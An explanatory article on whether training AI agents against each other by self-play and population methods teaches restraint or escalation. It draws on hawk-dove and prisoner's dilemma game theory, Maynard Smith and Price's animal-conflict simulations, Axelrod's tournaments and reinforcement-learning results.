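# Does training AI systems against each other teach restraint or escalation?

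## Self-play, population training and the games used to study conflict

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Developers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, poker and several video games. In most of these projects the agents compete, and they may learn more than skill from it. An agent trained against rivals might learn to hold back because rivals retaliate, or it might learn to take what it can, strike first and answer each attack with a stronger one.

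Nobody has settled whether training AI systems against each other teaches restraint or escalation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, gives the example of whether agents rewarded for outscoring others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded only for their own score, and describes such questions as "largely unanswered".

Restraint means forgoing an immediate gain from attacking or exploiting another agent. Escalation means raising the level of harm or threat in a conflict, whether by striking first or by responding more harshly. Deterrence is restraint that holds because retaliation would make an attack unprofitable.

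Some experiments train agents against each other. Others take agents that are already trained, often language models that learned from human text, and place them in a game together. The second kind can show that a model is aggressive, but the model did not learn that aggression from its opponent in the game.

### How agents learn from reward, from copies of themselves and in populations

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts by acting more or less at random. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that gives each available action a probability) and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent maximises the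 expected sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The sum includes harm and fairness only if a developer writes them into the reward. Training makes aggression more likely if aggression raises the sum, and the same is true of patience.

Learning is more complicated when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment changes as the others update their policies. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

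Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) starts from a simple version, in which one agent learns to race against a frozen copy of itself. When the learner stops improving, the newly trained version replaces the frozen opponent and the next round begins. The learner therefore always faces an opponent of about its own level, which is a large part of why the method works.

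Self-play's best-known weakness shows up in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest copy learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. The same fault appears in more complex settings. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past ones. One remedy, fictitious self-play, draws opponents from all earlier versions of the agent. A refinement called prioritised fictitious self-play more often picks the versions that the learner finds hard to beat. The pool of opponents matters for the study of conflict because it determines which attacks the learner will ever see punished.

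Self-play is widely used. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reached a vastly superhuman level at Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces, for a few thousand dollars. Their program played 163 million practice games, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. It beat a four-time world champion by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws, in the match recorded in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. In robotics, Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a soccer policy that learned in simulation by playing recent versions of itself.

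Language models are now trained this way too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers SPIRAL, which uses zero-sum games (one side's gain is exactly the other's loss), and MARSHAL, which mixes cooperative and competitive games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these settings involve only two players. Researchers are increasingly training models on games with more players and hidden teams as well. The main result of this work is better reasoning, which doesn't show how such a model would treat an opponent it could exploit.

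Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that govern how a network learns. Each member of the population trains on its own for a while, then compares its score with the others. A low-scoring member copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly at random, and continues training. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) describes one common rule, which ranks all the networks, replaces the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, and multiplies settings by 0.8 or 1.2.

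In the original work, the members did not play one another but were trained on tasks such as Atari games and translation. When they do play one another, a member's score depends on who else is in the population, and the procedure starts to resemble natural selection. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two loops, an inner one in which agents learn and an outer one that replicates the fittest few. Because of this resemblance, evolutionary game theory, which comes from biology, can be useful here.

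### The prisoner's dilemma and the hawk-dove game

In Go or Stratego, restraint cannot benefit a player, because whatever one player gives up the other gains. The question of restraint arises only in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Most of the theory is based on two such games.

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

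| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

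In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter test, evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. Formally, S is stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T), where E(S, T) is the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. Defection meets the first condition in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because a defector among defectors earns 1 and a lone cooperator among them earns 0.

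Maynard Smith and Price also introduced the hawk-dove game, known in political science as chicken. Two players compete for a prize worth V. Hawks always fight for it, while doves yield to hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C. The table shows the row player's average payoff, with numbers for V = 4 and C = 10.

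| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Suppose a share p of the population plays hawk and players meet at random. A hawk's expected payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The hawk's payoff minus the dove's is (V − pC)/2, so hawks spread when p is below V/C and decline when it is above. As long as V is smaller than C, their share settles at V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, that is 40%.

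When 20% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2.6 and a dove 1.6, but at 60% a hawk averages −0.2 and a dove 0.8. At 40% both average 1.2. This is worse than the 2 each would get in a population of only doves, but that population cannot last, because a lone hawk would get 4 at every meeting. If V is larger than C, playing hawk is better whatever the other player does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

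A single strategy that plays hawk 40% of the time is also evolutionarily stable, this time by the second condition. Every alternative earns as much against it as it earns against itself. But against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the 40% strategy earns 5(0.4 − q)² more than the mutant earns against its own kind, which is positive for every q other than 0.4.

Even at the stable mix of 40% hawks, 16 in every 100 meetings are fights between two hawks. The game also has two Nash equilibria without fighting, in which one player always plays hawk and the other always yields. These can arise when players can tell their roles apart. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, give the example of buyers and sellers. They note that in most existing models, one such population becomes all hawks and the other all doves from almost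 any starting point. In their own model, however, both populations can stay mixed and keep fighting if some newcomers base their choice on a handful of past encounters.

The results above concern players who inherit or copy a strategy, whereas Bouteiller and colleagues studied players who learn one. They simulated 200,000 reinforcement learning agents that met at random for single rounds of hawk-dove and adjusted their policies after each round. With naive learners, the population's average policy settled at the mixed equilibrium, as the evolutionary calculation predicts, but most individuals drifted close to always playing hawk or always playing dove. A developer who took one agent from that run could get either type. The result also depends on random matching, since fixed pairs would each end up with one permanent hawk and one permanent dove.

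### The basic calculation of deterrence

Neither game, played once, leaves room for a threat, because nobody can answer an attack in a later round. Repetition changes that. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a chance w of another, and that the opponent cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for ever. (This is a harsh example of a retaliator, a strategy that never attacks first but fights back when attacked.)

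A player that always cooperates expects 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player that defects at once gets 5 now, and after that the best it can do is 1 a round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation pays when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying through by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. At w = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, so the threat deters defection. At w = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so the threat fails.

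A long future can sustain cooperation only if players punish defection. Against an opponent that never does, defecting earns 5 every round and beats cooperating at any w. When w is above 0.5, two players who already cooperate can keep doing so, but training may not get them there, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every w.

Deterrence also depends on the discount factor, γ. If an agent counts the next round's reward at γ times its value, then w × γ must reach 0.5, rather than w alone. With w = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the product is 0.45, so the agent does better by defecting even though the game will probably go on for a long time. A developer can remove deterrence by choosing a low γ, perhaps without noticing.

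### Four reasons for peace, and two kinds of arms race

Agents may be peaceful after competitive training because they are deterred by the threat of retaliation, but also because they haven't discovered how to attack, they avoid each other, or they value each other's payoffs. Their behavior can look the same in all four cases for a long time.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows that agents can discover new strategies late in training. Two teams learned hide-and-seek by self-play in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them; seekers scored the reverse. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders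 began to lock the ramps away at the edge of the area. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort, and the hiders responded by locking every box first. Anyone who had stopped the run at 200 million games would have seen forts that looked safe only because the seekers had not yet learned to ride boxes.

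It is just as easy to mistake avoidance for restraint. Agents that stay in opposite corners of a large map have no occasion to fight, but they might fight on a smaller one.

An agent that values the other player's payoff as much as its own would cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even with a stranger who cannot retaliate. If each player earned the sum of both payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator would earn 6, while defecting would earn 5. Against a defector, cooperating would earn 5 and defecting 2.

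An agent is deterred only if it holds back because it expects retaliation. If the other side loses its ability to hit back and nothing else changes, a deterred agent attacks as soon as it finds out. An experimenter can establish deterrence only by interfering with the expected retaliation.

An "arms race" can mean escalation in skill or in harm. The hide-and-seek teams went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, which is an arms race in skill. The reward for spotting a hider stayed the same throughout, and no agent could injure another. The seekers became far better at seeking without becoming more belligerent. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, is not evidence of belligerence either, because the rules reward capturing pieces. To show escalation in harm, an experiment has to give the agent a milder option that would serve it about as well, or a conflict it could decline, and then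 measure how often it strikes first and how hard it retaliates. Skill and harm are still connected, because in a game with damaging moves, a more skilful agent will find more of them.

There are three main views of what competitive training does. The first is that it teaches restraint, because retaliators do better than aggressors when opponents can hit back. The second is that it teaches escalation, because naive learners find the immediate gain from attacking and settle into mutual defection. The third is that the result depends on how large the prize is, how much agents lose by fighting and how scarce resources are.

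## The case for restraint: strategies that retaliate but never strike first

The idea that competition produces restraint comes from biology. Deer, snakes and antelope fight over mates and territory but seldom seriously injure each other, though many have weapons that could kill. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) collected such cases and asked why the animals hold back.

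Most biologists at the time explained limited fighting by arguing that a species whose members killed each other would be less likely to survive. But natural selection works mainly on individuals, and an individual that fought to kill would seem to win more mates than its rivals. Maynard Smith and Price therefore looked for a way limited fighting could benefit the individual fighter. Any explanation of restraint in AI agents also has to show how it benefits the individual agent, because training usually rewards each agent for its own score, however violent the population becomes.

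### Limited war in the 1973 simulation

In their computer model, two animals compete for a prize and take turns. On each turn, an animal can fight conventionally (for example, by wrestling or display), attack dangerously, or retreat, which ends the contest. A dangerous attack has a 10% chance of causing a serious injury, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. Winning is worth 60 points, retreating unhurt 0 and serious injury −100. An animal loses 2 points each time an attack only scratches it, and animals that avoid serious injury earn up to 20 more points if the contest is short. All the animals are equally strong, and none remembers earlier contests.

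Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies. The hawk attacks until it wins or is seriously injured. The mouse, which corresponds to the dove, never attacks and retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. The bully attacks opponents that fight conventionally, but stops when the opponent attacks and retreats if it is attacked again. The retaliator fights conventionally and answers every attack with an attack. The prober-retaliator is similar, but 5% of the time it attacks unprovoked. It keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't hit back, and otherwise returns to conventional fighting.

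They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table gives the row strategy's average payoff against each opponent.

| | Hawk | Bully | Prober-retaliator | Retaliator | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.9 | −18.1 | 80.0 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 80.0 |
| **Prober-retaliator** | −20.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
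| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Each column shows how the five strategies would do in a population that consists almost entirely of one of them. Hawks thrive among mice, but in a population of hawks, a hawk averages −19.5, while a mouse, which runs away at once, gets 19.5. In a population of retaliators, a retaliator averages 29.0, a prober-retaliator 26.9, a bully 11.9 and a hawk −18.1. Only the mouse does as well as the retaliators, because the two never fight. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that a population would come to consist mainly of retaliators or prober-retaliators.

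Limited war wins in this model because retaliation lowers the hawk's payoff and an animal that retreats unhurt can compete for another mate later. If each attack had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, the victim would rarely be able to hit back, and hawk would be evolutionarily stable. Hawk would also do best if the penalty for retreating were as large as the penalty for serious injury, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life. But if the penalty for injury were 500 points, selection would favour caution even more strongly.

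Conflict can be wasteful even when neither side can hurt the other. Maynard Smith and Price also analysed contests of this kind, where the side prepared to wait longer wins. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival that waited slightly longer would always win. If the prize is worth v, the stable strategy is to choose a wait at random, with probability density (1/v)exp(−x/v), where x is the loss from waiting that long. On average, each side then loses v/2 by waiting, which equals the value of an even chance of the prize, so the waiting uses up all the gain.

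### Corrections to the 1973 result

Mice and retaliators both earn 29.0 against a retaliator, and both also earn 29.0 against a mouse. Retaliator therefore fails the second condition for evolutionary stability, which requires it to do better against mice than mice do against each other. Selection neither favours nor removes mice, so their numbers can drift upward by chance.

Mice in turn give aggression an advantage. A prober-retaliator scores 2.1 less than a retaliator would against a retaliator, but 27.7 more against a mouse. If a share m of the population are mice and nearly all the rest are retaliators, probing does better when 27.7m is greater than 2.1(1 − m), or once m exceeds 7%. Maynard Smith and Price gave this figure and remarked that a real population always contains some young, old or sick animals that behave like mice.

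In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) used replicator equations to track the five strategies over time. In these equations, a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. Retaliators took over whenever the prize was worth more than the time a contest wasted, even if the prize outweighed the harm of an injury. But chance fluctuations could let in enough mice for the aggressive strategies to return, and retaliators might then take over again, repeating the cycle. When the prize was worth less than the wasted time, the stable outcome was a mixture of retaliators and bullies.

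Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, reported that adjusting a four-strategy version of the game to make the retaliator properly stable also creates a rival stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and bullies. The 1973 payoffs allow such a mixture too. With 58% hawks and 42% bullies, both average about 20.4, while a new mouse would get 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4. So none of the three could invade, although all the animals would be better off in a population of retaliators. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, because a population that starts aggressive enough can stay that way.

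### Hawks, doves and retaliators

The hawk-dove game shows the drift more simply. A retaliator plays hawk against hawks and dove against doves and other retaliators. With V = 4 and C = 10, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Hawk | Dove | Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Retaliator** | −3 | 2 | 2 |

Among retaliators, a hawk earns −3 and a retaliator earns 2, so hawks cannot invade. This holds for any prize V, as long as fighting does some harm (C > 0), because the hawk gets (V − C)/2 and the retaliator gets V/2. If V is larger than C, a few retaliators can even spread through a population of hawks, since they fight hawks on equal terms and share peacefully with each other. Without retaliators, a prize that large would turn the whole population into hawks. This is probably the strongest theoretical point in favour of deterrence.

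Doves, however, also earn 2 among retaliators, so their share of the population can grow by random drift. If doves make up a share d and retaliators the rest, a lone hawk earns 4d − 3(1 − d), or 7d − 3. Hawks invade when d is above 5/7, about 71%, because they then earn more than 2. For other payoffs the threshold is C/(V + C), so a larger prize (V) lowers it and more harmful fights (a higher C) raise it.

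Deterrence can therefore weaken once it has stopped attacks. When nobody attacks, doves and retaliators behave the same way and score the same, so selection does not preserve the willingness to fight back.

Hawks speed up the decay even when they fail to invade. If hawks make up a share h of the population, a dove earns 3h more than a retaliator, because the dove yields to hawks and loses nothing, while the retaliator fights them and loses 3 on average. Doves benefit when retaliators deter hawks, but don't share the losses from fighting them. They therefore gain on retaliators as long as any hawks are present, and each failed invasion leaves a smaller proportion of retaliators than before.

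Once doves pass the threshold, hawks spread, retaliators die out, and the population settles at the usual 40% hawks and 60% doves, with an average payoff of 1.2. A rare retaliator would earn 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0 there, so retaliators could not return.

Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, describe the same two outcomes for V = 2 and C = 4. If the population starts with few retaliators, it ends as a mixture of hawks and doves, but if it starts with enough of them, the hawks disappear and any proportion of doves and retaliators can persist. They then let players sometimes make a different move from the one they chose, and reduced these mistakes step by step. In their example, hawk was evolutionarily stable during the first third of this reduction. After that, the stable outcome was a mixture of hawks and doves, and retaliators could drive out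 hawks but then lost ground to doves.

Small changes in the payoffs matter just as much. If a retaliator got 2.1 and a dove 1.9 whenever the two met, doves could not spread by random drift. But if staying ready to fight lowered a retaliator's payoff by 0.1 per meeting, doves would steadily replace retaliators even without random drift.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In these models an animal retaliates within a single contest, whereas the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied retaliation over many rounds with the same opponent. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a tournament for which he invited researchers who had worked on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs, and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0,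 so two programs that always cooperated scored 600 each, and two that always defected scored 200 each. The program with the highest total across all its matches won.

The winner was tit for tat, the simplest entry, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, against 500 for the runner-up and 276 for the random program.

Tit for tat cannot outscore any opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It also never loses by more than 5 points. The score table reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) shows it losing to one program by 280 to 285 and to another by 225 to 230. It won the tournament because it scored about 600 points in each match against another peaceful program, while the more aggressive entries often scored fewer than 300 in their matches.

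The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first. Their scores against the random player show that all eight also retaliated. They scored between 441 and 598 points, while a program that always cooperated would average 300. The tournament therefore favoured retaliators, and its results are not evidence that unconditional cooperation would have done well.

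*Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) reports that the second tournament attracted 62 entries from people who had full information about the first. Match lengths were random this time, which made it harder for programs to plan a final defection. Tit for tat won again, even though every entrant could have designed a program to beat it.

Axelrod then turned the second tournament into a simple model of evolution, in which a program's share of the next generation depended on its score against the current mix of programs. Tit for tat became the most common program and remained so. One entry that scored well by exploiting weaker programs spread at first, then declined as those programs disappeared.

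In such a process, a small group of retaliators can break up a population of defectors if matches are long, even though that population is in equilibrium. In a 200-round match, two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each and two permanent defectors earn 200 each. When the two types meet, tit for tat earns 199 and the defector 204. If tit for tat makes up a share p of the population, it averages 199 + 401p, and defectors average 200 + 4p. Tit for tat therefore does better once p is above 1/397, or about 0.25%. In matches of only 10 rounds, it would need about 5.9%.

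In 1987 Axelrod published experiments that evolved strategies with a genetic algorithm, which copies and recombines the better performers and adds random changes. Each strategy specified a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. Against a fixed set of eight opponents from the second tournament, most runs produced something similar to tit for tat. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the evolved strategies did substantially better than tit for tat by defecting at the start and exploiting an opponent that let them. When the strategies played each other instead, cooperation first fell and then recovered, as strategies that rewarded cooperation and punished defection spread. This setup is the closest to training AI agents in a population, and its results support the case for restraint, although cooperation recovered only after a period of exploitation.

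### What the tournaments do and do not support

Rapoport and colleagues doubt that tit for tat deserves its reputation. They split the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and worked through all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. When only the eight nice programs competed, tit for tat tied for last place. In the original tournament, the ranking of those eight had depended largely on their results against two of the lower-ranked programs.

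This is a good argument against treating tit for tat as the best strategy, but it does little to weaken the case for restraint, because programs that never defect first won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments. Tit for tat also failed to win several later tournaments, and a single mistaken defection can make two copies of it retaliate against each other for a long time.

The choice of scoring rule matters more. Rapoport and colleagues point out that most sports rank competitors by matches won, and by that measure tit for tat came last, with no wins. Rankings by wins and by points were almost uncorrelated (−0.10). Developers often reward AI agents for winning, which gives an agent no reason to value the 600 points that it and its opponent could each earn by cooperating.

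Tit for tat also has the same weakness as the retaliator in the hawk-dove game. Unconditional cooperators score 600 against it and against each other, which is as much as tit for tat scores, so their share of the population can grow by chance. A permanent defector scores 1,000 against an unconditional cooperator and 204 against tit for tat, so it averages more than the others' 600 once unconditional cooperators reach about half the population.

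In the prisoner's dilemma, however, retaliating protects the player who does it. Against a defector, tit for tat earns 199 and an unconditional cooperator earns 0, so tit for tat becomes more common relative to cooperators as defectors spread, and can then drive the defectors out again. In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10, deterrence collapses and does not recover because retaliating leaves the player worse off.

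### Revenge and credible threats

A threat to retaliate may not be believable if fighting back leaves a player worse off than yielding. With V = 4 and C = 10, a player under attack gets −3 by fighting and 0 by yielding. If it cares only about its payoff in that meeting, it will yield, and a rival that knows this will attack.

A desire for revenge can solve the problem. Suppose hitting back gives the victim satisfaction worth 4. It now prefers fighting, at −3 + 4 = 1, to yielding at 0. A rival that knows this expects −3 from attacking instead of 4, so it does better by sharing the prize for 2. The vengeful player also gets 2 and never has to fight. The desire for revenge would do the player serious harm if it had to act on it often, but it helps if rivals can see it in advance. If they can't, they attack anyway and the vengeful player gets the −3 from fighting.

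Maynard Smith and Price came close to this argument. In their model, the best response to a hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal gains if its rivals take it for a reckless fighter. They suggested this is why the threat displays of some species look like maniacal fury. But when most animals fake their rage, selection favours those that call the bluff, so the signal lasts only if no animal can fake it. They gave musth as a possible example, a periodic state in male elephants during which glands at the temples release a dark fluid. Other elephants avoid a bull in musth, and he may keep a higher rank for some time afterwards.

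The elephant example fits a theory of aggression as well as a theory of deterrence. Others fear a bull in musth because he is dangerous to anyone nearby, whether or not they provoke him. Credibility alone cannot produce restraint, because a believable commitment helps an attacker who demands the whole prize just as it helps a defender who threatens to hit back.

Threats cannot replace fighting altogether, either. Maynard Smith and Price note that if animals never backed their threats with force, mutants that ignored threats would suffer no penalty and could spread.

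Whether the willingness to retaliate survives also depends on the kind of attacker. In the 1973 table, a mouse scores 19.5 against a hawk, while a retaliator scores −22.3. The retaliator does better than the mouse against a bully, by 57.1 to 19.5, and against a prober-retaliator, by 23.1 to 17.2. Resisting therefore works better than yielding against attackers that back down when they meet resistance, but worse against those that never back down.

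Cetin and Bingol (2018), in *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation*, found that a different defence, refusing to play with known defectors, can also weaken over time. Each of the 100 simulated agents had a fixed tendency to defect and could remember a set number of others. Both traits could mutate between generations. Agents refused to play with anyone they remembered as having defected at least half the time. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, memory shrank over the generations, and defectors then took over. Memory had become a handicap because defectors that refused to play each other missed the 1 point they would have earned from mutual defection, and cooperators sometimes shunned a mostly cooperative partner after a few unlucky rounds.

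Cetin and Bingol then changed the payoffs so that an agent lost points whenever its partner defected. Moderate losses favoured larger memories, which protected cooperation, but extreme losses led back to defection. Agents could punish each other only by refusing to play, so this is evidence about shunning, not revenge. Still, the first half of the result resembles the drift from retaliators to doves. In both, a defence that brings no extra payoff tends to disappear, and the population becomes easy to exploit.

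### What the view predicts for trained agents

If training works like selection in these models, agents that compete in a mixed-motive game should attack often at first and less as their opponents learn to hit back. After enough training, they should rarely strike first but retaliate promptly. They should start attacking again if an experimenter removes their opponents' ability to retaliate.

Strategies that retaliate but never strike first should weaken during a long peace, because an agent that nobody has attacked for millions of games gets no reward for being good at retaliation. Further training may erase the skill, much as self-play agents forget how to beat opponents they no longer meet. To preserve deterrence, a developer would have to keep some aggressive opponents in the training pool, preferably ones that back down when they meet resistance.

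These predictions assume that the victim survives the first attack and can respond. Maynard Smith and Price met this condition with a 10% injury rate and many moves per contest, and Axelrod met it with 200 rounds per match. If a single strike can decide the game, the threat of retaliation deters little. If the response comes only at a later meeting, the two agents must also meet again and the victim must recognise its attacker. An agent that draws a new, anonymous opponent from a large population every time can attack one and let somebody else suffer the retaliation.

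In these models, the retaliators also exist from the start. Maynard Smith and Price programmed theirs, and a human entrant submitted tit for tat. A reinforcement learning agent that starts from random play has to discover retaliation by trial and error, and it gains by attacking its opponents until they learn to retaliate too.

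## The case for escalation: agents that learn only from their own reward

Agents that learn only from their own reward begin to exploit each other early in training, before any of them has learned to retaliate. They rarely return to cooperation.

### Why naive learners slide into defection

The simplest case is a pair of players without memory in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. One cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is

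3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Many training algorithms follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the expected reward changes as the policy changes. The first player controls only p, so its gradient is the derivative with respect to p:

−1 − q = −(1 + q).

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the gradient lies between −1 and −2, so the learner keeps lowering p whatever the other player does. The pull towards defection is twice as strong against a player who always cooperates as against one who always defects. A neural network adjusts p indirectly, through its weights, so p falls at a different speed but still falls.

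Suppose both players start by cooperating 90% of the time, and at each step each player changes its probability of cooperating by a tenth of the gradient of its own expected payoff. After one step they cooperate 71% of the time, after three steps 39%, and after seven steps not at all. Their average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1 per round.

Each player's own changes always help it a little. The loss comes from the other player's changes, because the first player's payoff rises with q at a rate of 4 − p, which is at least 3. A naive learner ignores this effect because it treats q as fixed. If each player earned the sum of both payoffs instead, its gradient would be 3 − 2q, which is always positive, and both would learn to cooperate.

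This derivation rules out deterrence from the start, because a player without memory cannot respond to a defection. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, gave simulated players a memory of the last round, which is enough to play tit for tat. Each player occasionally considered a slightly different strategy and switched if that would raise its own long-run payoff. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. Even so, of 100,000 pairs that started with random strategies, only about 6% ended in mutual cooperation, and the overwhelming majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started out always defecting never escaped, whatever the benefit of cooperation.

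### Early experiments and some exceptions

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) is an early study of this problem with Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the total reward each action will bring in each situation, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. All the agents in the study learned to play optimally against tit for tat, which means cooperating if later rounds count for enough. They struggled much more against another learner, because the opponent kept changing and neither side began with a policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents that considered more past rounds and explored for longer did best. The agents without memory always learned to defect, according to Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*.

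These results also fit the case for restraint, because an agent learns to cooperate with an opponent that already retaliates. But when both agents start untrained, neither has such an opponent to learn from.

Agents can learn to cooperate even without memory. Waltman and Kaymak studied Q-learners that explore an action less often the worse it looks compared with the alternative. They set the payoffs at 9 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. They did 50 runs of 500,000 rounds at each of four learning rates, and at each rate 48 to 50 of the runs ended in mutual cooperation.

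The explanation is easiest to see if each agent expects an action to pay what it paid last time. When both players cooperate, each expects 9 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, because it got 1 when it last defected. The gap is 8, so they rarely try defecting. When both defect, each expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. The gap is only 1, so they try cooperating more often. If both try it in the same round, each gets 9 and continues cooperating.

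In general, cooperation wins if the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is more than twice what a lone cooperator loses compared with mutual defection. The gain must be more than twice the loss because both agents have to experiment at the same time to leave mutual defection, while only one has to experiment to leave mutual cooperation. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is exactly twice the loss, and the formula puts mutual cooperation at a third of the time. With payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0, no run ended in cooperation. When the agents explored at a rate that ignored the gap, cooperation did not emerge in theory, although it sometimes did in the simulations.

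In this kind of cooperation, a player would get 10 by defecting, but its outdated estimate is 1. It cooperates because it has not discovered how much an attack would bring, not because it is deterred.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) provide a stronger counterexample in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They prove that Q-learners that remember the last round can move, in self-play, from always defecting to a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects. A player who defects against it therefore gains for one round and then suffers a round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes.

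The proof requires the agents to start with optimistic estimates, so that each initially overrates cooperation after a round of mutual defection. It also assumes that both players use the same table of estimates, which lets them switch to cooperation in the same round. Two separately trained agents would do so only by luck.

The punishment must also be harsh enough. Under the usual payoffs, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in the next round. For the loss to outweigh the gain, the discount factor would have to exceed 2/2 = 1, which is impossible, so the result does not cover the standard game. It does hold when the payoff for mutual cooperation is higher relative to the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Bertrand and colleagues observed the same shift in agents that use neural networks, so naive self-play can teach restraint under favourable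 conditions.

### Language models trained for their own reward

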